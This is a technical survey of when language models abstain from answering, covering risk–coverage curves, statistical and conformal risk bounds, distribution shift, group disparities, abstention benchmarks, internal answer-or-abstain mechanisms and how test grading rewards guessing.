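Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. Abstaining on the less confident half of the questions cuts the error rate among answered questions from 40% to 20%. To avoid errors entirely, the system has to stop at 30% coverage, because it can't withhold the wrong answer at rank 4 without also withholding every answer below it, including the correct ones at ranks 5, 6 and 8. If the answers at ranks 4 and 8 had swapped places, the system could have answered six questions without an error.

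Risk doesn't always fall as the system abstains more often. Moving from 60% coverage to 40% raises the risk from 17% to 25%, because the system drops two correct answers and keeps the confident error.

The area under the curve is a common summary, and lower is better. The average risk over the ten rows approximates this area. It is 0.19, and would be 0.11 if the answers at ranks 4 and 8 were swapped. A model trained to say "I don't know" may have no adjustable threshold, in which case it gives a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares such a model with a threshold rule at the same coverage. Otherwise, a system could look better just because it answered fewer questions.

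The curve depends only on the order of the answers. Squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, but the ranking and every row of the table would stay the same. This is true of any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Such a rescaling can improve a model's calibration, but it can't move the error at rank 4.

Correcting the confidence scores does change what happens at a fixed threshold. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, 2,000 trivia questions and used P(True) as the confidence score. They then corrected the scores using 500 other questions. The average squared error of the scores fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while their AUROC stayed at 0.779.

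The system used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Averaged over both thresholds, the correction cut coverage from 71.0% to 20.2% and selective risk from 35.7% to 23.0%. The average score per question rose from −0.075, which is worse than never answering, to +0.024. The uncorrected confidence scores were too high, so the system had answered questions on which it should have abstained.

A system needs a better ranking to improve the curve itself. Terven and colleagues trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Its AUROC was 0.852. With this checker, the system answered more questions (30.9%) and had a lower error rate on them (14.5%). The marking accepted only exact matches with listed answers, so it counted some correct answers as errors because they were worded differently. Re-marking a sample of the responses by hand left the checker's advantage almost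 unchanged.

### A bound on selective risk

The first three answers in the table contain no errors, but nobody should conclude that the system makes no errors at that threshold. Three answers are too few. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method calculates how high the true risk could plausibly be:

1. The designer chooses a maximum risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee will fail.
2. They collect labelled examples that the model did not train on, and rank them by confidence.
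3. For one possible threshold, they count the n answers that pass it and the k errors among them.
4. They find the error rate b at which a result this good would be very unlikely. If the true error rate were b, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer in n answers would be only δ′.
5. If b is below r*, they try a lower threshold, which gives more answers. Otherwise they try a higher one.

The equation in step 4 is

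sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The search halves the range at each step, so 5,000 examples need only about 13 tries. Each try has its own chance of a misleading result. Dividing δ by the number of tries to get δ′ keeps the total chance of failure below δ.

When there are no errors, the equation reduces to b = 1 − δ′^(1/n). For a single threshold with δ′ = 0.05, three error-free answers show only that the risk is probably below 63%. The bound falls to 3.0% with 100 error-free answers and to 1.0% with 300.

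Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Without abstaining, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They asked for a risk of at most 1% and allowed the guarantee to fail with a probability of 0.001. The resulting rule answered 78.6% of about 5,000 new pictures and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a poor one, because the method checks the errors directly and never treats the score as a probability. A poor score lowers coverage, and in the extreme case no threshold passes the check.

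*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. The designer lists K possible thresholds before seeing which answers are correct and computes a bound for each, using δ/K in place of δ. The designer then chooses the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the bound within the limit. If no threshold meets the limit, the method reports that the risk level is "unattainable", which is more informative for a user than a strict-sounding threshold with no guarantee.

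With δ = 0.05, a hundred answers without an error support a bound of 3.0% for a single threshold, but dividing δ by K for 20 possible thresholds raises the bound to 5.8%. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm omits this division and takes its thresholds from the observed scores, so their theorem doesn't cover it as written. Anyone using the method should follow the theorem rather than the printed algorithm.

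### Conformal abstention

Another family of methods comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns past errors into guarantees about the next case. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to language models. Their confidence score is the number of repeated answers that agree in meaning. The rule then works as follows:

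1. Take n calibration questions whose correct answers are known.
2. For each threshold, count the wrong answers, e, that the system would release.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (e + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the chosen limit.

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may release wrong answers to at most 49 of them, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05. The extra 1 is for the next question, which the rule counts as an error in advance. If that question is like the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the system will release a wrong answer to it is at most 5%.

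The 5% limit is an average over possible calibration sets as well as questions, so the true rate can be above 5% with an unlucky set. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give more cautious versions that hold with high probability for the calibration set actually used.

The 5% limit applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains. It limits the top line of the formula for selective risk and leaves the bottom line free:

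selective risk = chance of releasing an error ÷ coverage.

If the system answers 20% of questions, its selective risk can be as high as 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25%, five times the stated limit. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 200 and could get 50 of them wrong.

| Coverage | Highest selective risk under a 5% limit on released errors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |

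The proof that the method limits released errors relies on the fact that raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers released. But selective risk can rise with the threshold, as it did when coverage fell from 60% to 40% in the ten-answer example.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that people care more about whether an answer is correct once they have received it. Their method fixes the coverage first, by placing the threshold so that the system answers a chosen share of questions. It then uses Bayes' rule:

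P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) × P(correct) ÷ P(answered).

Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions, and the rule releases 50% of its answers, including 70% of the correct ones. Then 84% of the released answers are correct (0.7 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84). The published bound adds small corrections for the size of the calibration set.

The bound treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score 65%, which would inflate the bound in proportion. The result is better read as an estimate that improves with more data than as a strict guarantee.

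The "geometry" in the title refers to the confidence score, which Xu and colleagues compute from how much the parts of the network that hold factual knowledge contribute to the answer, how far they turn the model's internal representation, and whether the result points in a direction typical of correct answers. With Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the score's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.86 on six sets of questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a simple score based on token probabilities. On average, 75% of the answers the system released were correct.

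### Exchangeability and changing facts

All these guarantees require the calibration questions to resemble the questions that come later. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that every example is drawn independently from one unchanging source. Conformal methods need a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that reordering the data would not change their joint probability. If someone shuffled the new case in with the calibration cases, the data would give no clue about which case was new.

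This condition fails when facts change. In the earlier example of fast-changing facts, 95% of the answers were valid at the training cutoff but only about 61% two years later. A rule certified at the cutoff would release the same answers on both dates, so its error rate would rise from about 5% to 39%. The guarantee would still be mathematically correct, but only for the facts as they stood at the cutoff. The thresholds that Zhang and Choi tested failed in the same way once the 2018 answers were out of date.

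Some methods repair a guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new questions. Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this works only if the relation between questions and answers stays the same. Like the reweighting in multicalibration, it can handle a new mix of questions but not changed answers. If the answers change, the designer has to label new examples, and the new guarantee starts going out of date as soon as they are labeled.

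### Abstention when the questions change

Researchers noticed the problem before the current generation of models. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model to find answers in a given passage, using questions about Wikipedia articles. They tested it on an equal mixture of those and questions from another source, such as news articles or trivia. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on the familiar questions and 45% on the unfamiliar ones.

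As a result, the ranking mixed unfamiliar questions that the model would get wrong with familiar ones that it would get right. Using a threshold on its own probability, the model could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered 75% at the same accuracy.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the model's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. The training data combined familiar questions with questions from one unfamiliar source, and the test used a different unfamiliar source. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56%. Training on some unfamiliar questions evidently helped the classifier predict errors on others, although most of the gap between its ranking and a perfect one remained.

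The newer checker that Terven and colleagues trained on trivia questions had similar trouble when they applied it, unchanged, to questions people had typed into a search engine. Selective risk rose from 14.5% to 43.0%, and the system scored less than it would have by always abstaining. It still ranked these answers well, with an AUROC of 0.787, so part of the trouble was that the threshold had been set for other questions. Strict marking again exaggerated the errors, but correcting a sample of the marks did not show that answering was worthwhile.

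*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules on models that choose from a list of options, for instance to sort customer messages by topic. The ten changed test conditions included new subjects, changes in how often each option was correct, and lists that lacked the correct option. The target was a selective risk of 10%.

| Rule | Tests in which risk exceeded 10%, out of 27 |
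|---|---|
| Learned error score with a certified threshold | 3–5 |
| Highest probability with a certified threshold | 5–15 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 9–14 |

The certification allowed a 10% failure rate, so up to about three failures in 27 would have been within the limit even if nothing had changed. The learned score came close to that. But Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a change the designer has not seen, and they report how often the rules failed instead of promising a limit.

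The score also deliberately omits how different an input looks from the calibration data. Models often answer unusual inputs wrongly, but some unusual inputs are easy, and some questions that look familiar get confident wrong answers. Questions whose answers have changed over time are likely to fall into the last group, because they look the same as before. None of the ten test conditions involved facts that change over time, so how well the method handles them is unknown.

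### Adjusting the rule as errors come in

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach and let the rule correct itself. Their method concerns prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of possible answers meant to include the correct one, and not abstention. Suppose the sets should miss the correct answer 10% of the time. A setting, αₜ, controls how narrow the next set is, and after each case the system updates it:

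αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (0.1 − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, so the next set is wider. A success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, which pulls the long-run rate towards one miss in ten.

The proof needs no assumption about how the data change over time. With these numbers and a starting value of 0.1, the average miss rate after T cases is within 181/T of the target. The difference is therefore at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. In a test on daily share prices, the adaptive sets stayed close to their target through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed sets failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

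*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A system could miss far too often for months and still meet the guarantee by missing less often later, so the guarantee does not protect people who use the system during the bad months.

The method also requires prompt feedback on whether each set contained the right answer. For share prices, this feedback arrives the next day. But a person who receives an outdated name may never find out, or may not report it if they do. For a fact such as who coaches a club, the feedback would include the current answer, so storing that answer would be better than adjusting a threshold.

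### Questions that have no correct answer

Using a threshold on answer confidence makes sense if the main danger is a wrong answer to an answerable question. Kamath and colleagues found that this approach does poorly on questions the passage can't answer. Their two methods scored 53.1% and 54.0% on a test where always giving the more common response would have scored 48.9%.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One test used 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. The models answered those questions about as confidently as sound ones, so answer confidence detected false premises with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. Probes of the models' hidden states did better, at 0.69 to 0.73. Asking a model directly whether the question contained a false assumption gave 0.43 to 0.67.

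The probes had scored much higher, 0.97 to 0.99, on another test set. But a simple program that used only the words of the questions reached 0.87 on that set, because the unanswerable questions in it tend to be philosophical and sound different from the answerable ones. The same program reached only 0.59 on the Reddit questions, so the probes' lower results there are a better guide to what they can detect.

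Answer confidence was more useful for its usual purpose of separating correct from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 among answerable questions. The two signals therefore carry different information. Wen and colleagues' rule similarly uses separate functions for answerability and confidence. Wagner combined the two signals by answering only if each score passed its own threshold.

Each rule had to meet two limits with 90% confidence. It could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and release at most half of the model's wrong answers. The table shows how many correct answers each rule released for Llama-3.1-8B within these limits.

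| Rule | Correct answers released |
|---|---|
| Threshold on answer confidence | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Threshold on answerability | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| One learned score combining both signals | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Combining the signals clearly helped, and a learned combination did slightly better than two thresholds. Separate thresholds allow a separate limit for each kind of failure. But each model had only 8 to 17 correct answers, and the two-threshold rule met both limits for only two of the five models. A limit of one half on wrong answers is also very loose. Wagner could not certify a stricter one, partly because there were only about 20 wrong answers to test it on.

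The probe also helped decide when to prompt a model to look for false assumptions. A prompt telling Llama-3.1-8B to point them out made it object more often, to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Using the prompt only where the probe suspected a false premise cut these rates to 42% and 14%. Using it on the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 26% and 20%, so the probe did better than simply using the prompt less often.

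### Who benefits from abstention?

Abstaining can lower the average error rate while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in five image and text datasets. In one, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

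When a model was used to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the worst-performing group fell as it abstained more. The model had learned a shortcut that linked hair colour to gender. The shortcut made it confident in wrong answers about people who didn't fit the pattern, so abstaining when confidence was low removed correct answers and kept the errors.

The same mechanism can matter in medicine. Jones and colleagues also tested a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

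Jones and colleagues trained the models to do well on their worst-performing group instead of on average. This made accuracy similar across groups when the models never abstained, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. This method requires group labels in the training data, which aren't always possible to get.

More recent methods set a separate limit for each group. Saeed and colleagues certify one threshold for each known kind of input, and cite other recent work that controls risk within groups. In the 1,000-answer example, separate limits would expose the 38% error rate on changing matters, which the overall 10% rate hides.

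They also need more data, because each group's error rate must be bounded using only answers from that group. With the same 95% confidence as before, 30 answers without an error give an upper bound of 9.5% for a group, compared with 1.0% for a group with 300. A small group may therefore get fewer answers even if the model is just as accurate on it. All the answers about changing matters have the same score, so a threshold on that score could meet a 10% limit for them only by withholding them all.

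## Do language models abstain when they should?

The rules in the previous section work outside the model and compare a score with a threshold before anyone sees the answer. Most chatbot users have no such rule, so they depend on the model itself to say "I don't know".

### When the model lacks the answer

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how models respond when they don't know a fact. The benchmarking company launched this version in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models must answer without web search. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company reports three measures:

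- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions;
- net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions;
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12 ÷ 21 = 57%, but it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%.

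Of the questions Fable failed to answer correctly, it answered 57% wrongly and abstained or answered in part on the rest. This doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. The table compares Fable with two invented models on 1,000 questions. Selective risk here counts partial answers as unanswered.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or none | Net score | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
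|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (implied) | 790 | 120 | 90 | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Cautious model | 500 | 20 | 480 | 48 | 4% | 4% |
| Weak model | 50 | 38 | 912 | 1 | 4% | 43% |

The cautious and weak models have the same hallucination rate, 4%, but the cautious one gets ten times as many questions right. Of the answers the weak model gives, 43% are wrong, despite its low hallucination rate. This happens with real models too. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

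A model's hallucination rate can rise because it has learned more correct answers. Suppose the cautious model learned the answers to 400 of the questions it had declined. It would then have 900 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 80 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 4% to 20%, even though it made no new errors.

Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy can't have been much above 66%. It made so few errors that a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three, and versions of Fable held all three places. It therefore answered at least 13% fewer of the questions correctly than Fable did, but it rarely guessed when it didn't have an answer.

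Which of the two behaviours is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, so it rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If an error counted nine times as much as a correct answer, Fable would score 790 − 9 × 120 = −290 on the 1,000 questions, and the cautious model would score 500 − 9 × 20 = 320. The cautious model scores higher once an error counts more than 2.9 times as much as a correct answer.

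The most accurate models also had this weakness on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at just under 30%. All but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, and even the best net scores were barely above 0. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the newer one dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 reflects real progress.

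### Questions with no valid answer

Every question in that test has an accepted answer, so a model can always do better by knowing more. A model should also abstain when a question has no valid answer. Wagner found that detecting such questions requires a different signal from detecting wrong answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test models on these questions. Its 20 data sets mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. The latter cover five broad problems: unknown answers, missing or unclear details, false premises, matters of opinion, and outdated information. In one example, a dog's owner states a drug's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made some mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

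The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Pointing out the problem or asking for the missing detail counts as abstaining. A small Llama model classified whether each response abstained, and it was right in 88% of the cases people checked.

The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Their recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. When the models did abstain, they were usually right to, so their main problem was answering when they should have abstained. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did barely better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

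Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training is meant to improve. Letting them reason longer generally raised their accuracy on answerable questions, but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer.

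Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. However, the developers of Tülu 3 released a version from each stage of post-training, and abstention also fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The decline may not be inevitable, because *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward improved abstention.

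The published results don't cover the leading models of late 2026. Later researchers have used the benchmark on small models. For example, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) ran 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts on versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The 24% figure therefore describes an earlier generation, and only testing would show whether it applies to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

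AbstentionBench also shows that abstention on changing facts is hard to test. It counts a question as outdated if the answer changed after the latest training cutoff among the models tested. Models that were more accurate on the data set's other questions tended to abstain less on the outdated ones.

The label marking a question as one the model should abstain on also goes out of date. A model with a later training cutoff may give the new answer correctly, and a benchmark that kept the old label would count this as a failure to abstain. Whether a model should abstain can depend on its cutoff, so testers have to update the labels as well as the answer key.

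A prompt describing when a model should abstain improved recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without much loss of precision. Some of the failures therefore depended on the models' instructions.

### Do models act on their confidence?

A model might answer too readily because it has no useful estimate of its own uncertainty, or because it doesn't act on the estimate it has. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested this in four phases that used the same factual questions.

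In the first phase, models chose among four answers and could not abstain. The researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities, which they corrected using 1,000 separate questions. They also asked the models to state their confidence. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and advised the model to be "safe" rather than "sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easy it was to find relevant information. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about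 77%.

This shows that GPT-4o followed its confidence, but not that it abstained on the right questions. Abstaining reduced the share of questions it answered correctly from 63.7% to 30.0%, and the share it answered wrongly from 36.3% to 13.4%. That removed about 53% of the correct answers and 63% of the errors, while abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have removed about 57% of each.

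In the third phase, the researchers directly changed confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly, some with high confidence and some with low, and computed the difference between its average activations in the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions. Without this intervention, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

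This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers caused the change. But they chose the two groups by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the "abstain" option. The added activations may therefore have encoded a preference for abstaining as well as a lack of confidence. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered also changed little, from 59.2% when it answered a third of all questions to 53.7% when it answered 93%.

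In the last phase, the researchers told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold exactly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although it had been instructed to answer in such cases.

### When the penalty rises

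Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less sensible behaviour. They told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose a set number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. By the rule derived earlier, a model should answer only if its confidence is above about 9% at the lowest penalty and 99% at the highest.

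The models hardly abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers grew, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they got most questions wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is reassuring because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

Instead of letting the models decide when to abstain, Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to each model's stated confidence and recalculated its score. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

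| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule removed much of the loss for every model, but none did better than always abstaining. Even a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence for an answer, so the rule withheld most of GPT-5 nano's answers and brought its score close to 0. It helped Qwen3-Next less because that model stated very high confidence in answers that were usually wrong. Making the decision outside the model ensures that abstention depends on the penalty, but the confidence scores still need correcting.

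### How both results can be true

The two studies varied different things, so their findings about whether models use their confidence can both be true. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.4, whatever the penalty. Confidence would explain all of its decisions across questions, but raising the penalty from 1 to 99 would not change them, even though the right threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.99. The model uses its confidence, but its fixed threshold is too low for both penalties.

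The instructions also differed. The four-phase experiments stated the threshold as a percentage, so a model only had to compare two numbers. Wang and colleagues gave a penalty instead, so the model had to work out the threshold. The advice to be safe in the second phase and the numbered option for abstaining probably made abstention more likely.

Some results from the four-phase experiments look a lot like those of Wang and colleagues. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 versions of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but left it out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

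The positive findings therefore apply to models that abstain often enough to study, under prompts that get them to abstain. They show that confidence can control abstention, but not that a model in ordinary use will abstain at a threshold that suits how serious its errors would be.

### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an internal mechanism that affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answers or abstains. By default, a group of internal signals leads the model to respond that it lacks enough information. When a question mentions someone the model has learned a lot about, another signal suppresses this default and lets it answer.

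The model answered a question about Michael Jordan, the basketball player, but declined to answer one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model consistently answered that Batkin played chess.

The same mistake can happen without any intervention. The familiarity signal responds to the name, not to whether the model has the particular fact needed for a valid answer. If the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person, the signal may still switch off the default, and the model then produces a plausible but false answer.

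This could matter for facts that change, such as who coaches Paris Saint-Germain. The club's name is familiar whoever the coach is, so the signal would presumably favour answering even after the coach had left. Anthropic didn't test such questions. Its method also captures only part of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and the finding comes from one model, which is no longer current.

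Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts that control this decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first token, they compared its strongest candidate for beginning an answer with its strongest candidate for beginning an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". The difference is

Δ = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token,

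where the scores are the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' activations contained useful information about which questions they couldn't answer. But Δ was still zero or more on 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means the models leaned towards answering them. This share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

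Nguyen and colleagues weakened individual parts of the network, measured how Δ changed, and found that about 5% of the parts in a typical model influenced the decision to answer or abstain. The parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the lead that answering already had. Strengthening the first group tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening the second group a thousandfold did little to stop the models answering unanswerable questions.

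Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained by default and answered only when something suppressed that default, whereas these ten models tended towards an answer first. Differences in training or in research methods may explain this. In both accounts, a model can contain evidence that it should abstain and still answer.

A small classifier that took the relevant parts as input used that evidence better. Its decisions to answer or abstain were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the sign of Δ, and it abstained unnecessarily far less often.

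### Reasoning models and flawed problems

A model that reasons at length has more chances to detect a flaw in a question. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, would abstain when they detected one. They used competition mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved.

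The models abstained on between 17% and 54% of the unsolvable problems. Sometimes they invented the missing information. In a question about the price of an appliance, one model assumed a shipping and handling charge that the problem hadn't mentioned and used it to calculate an answer. In other cases they never finished. On a problem that used an undefined operation, one model kept returning to the possibility that information was missing until it reached its 10,000-token limit.

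Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an immediate answer, to see what the models had recognised so far. In over half the cases where a model had got stuck, it answered "I don't know" at least once. The models could also often explain what was wrong with a problem that they had gone on to answer.

These tests probably overstate how much the models had recognised. Interrupting a model many times gives it many chances to abstain, and asking why a question is unanswerable reveals that the question has a flaw. Liu and colleagues avoided giving this hint by training probes to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems while the models reasoned. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and was above 80% for most models by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

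The probes show that the activations carried information about the flaw. The word "knowingly" in the title overstates this evidence, since a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest why the models didn't use this information. When interrupted, the models answered "I don't know" less often and with lower confidence in failed cases than in cases where they finally abstained.

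Liu and colleagues then monitored the activations and encouraged a model to abstain when they suggested that the problem was unsolvable.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | With monitoring | Correct on solvable problems | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
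| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points while accuracy on solvable problems changed little, so the models were not simply abstaining more on everything. The improvement was largest for the models that had abstained least.

A model could find the flaws in these problems by reading the text carefully, but the question "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" contains no sign that the coach has changed. A monitor for outdated answers would have to rely on other signs, such as those that Elbadry and colleagues' drift probe detected, or the system would have to look up the answer.

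## Can grading and training teach models to abstain?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom abstain partly because of how tests are marked. Developers choose between versions of a model largely by their scores on standard tests, and most of those tests give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer.

### Why guessing never loses

If a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. As long as some response would earn the point, at least one response has a nonzero chance of earning it. This is the earlier threshold rule with an error penalty of 0.

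On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. This suggests that GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, rather than because it was less able to answer the questions.

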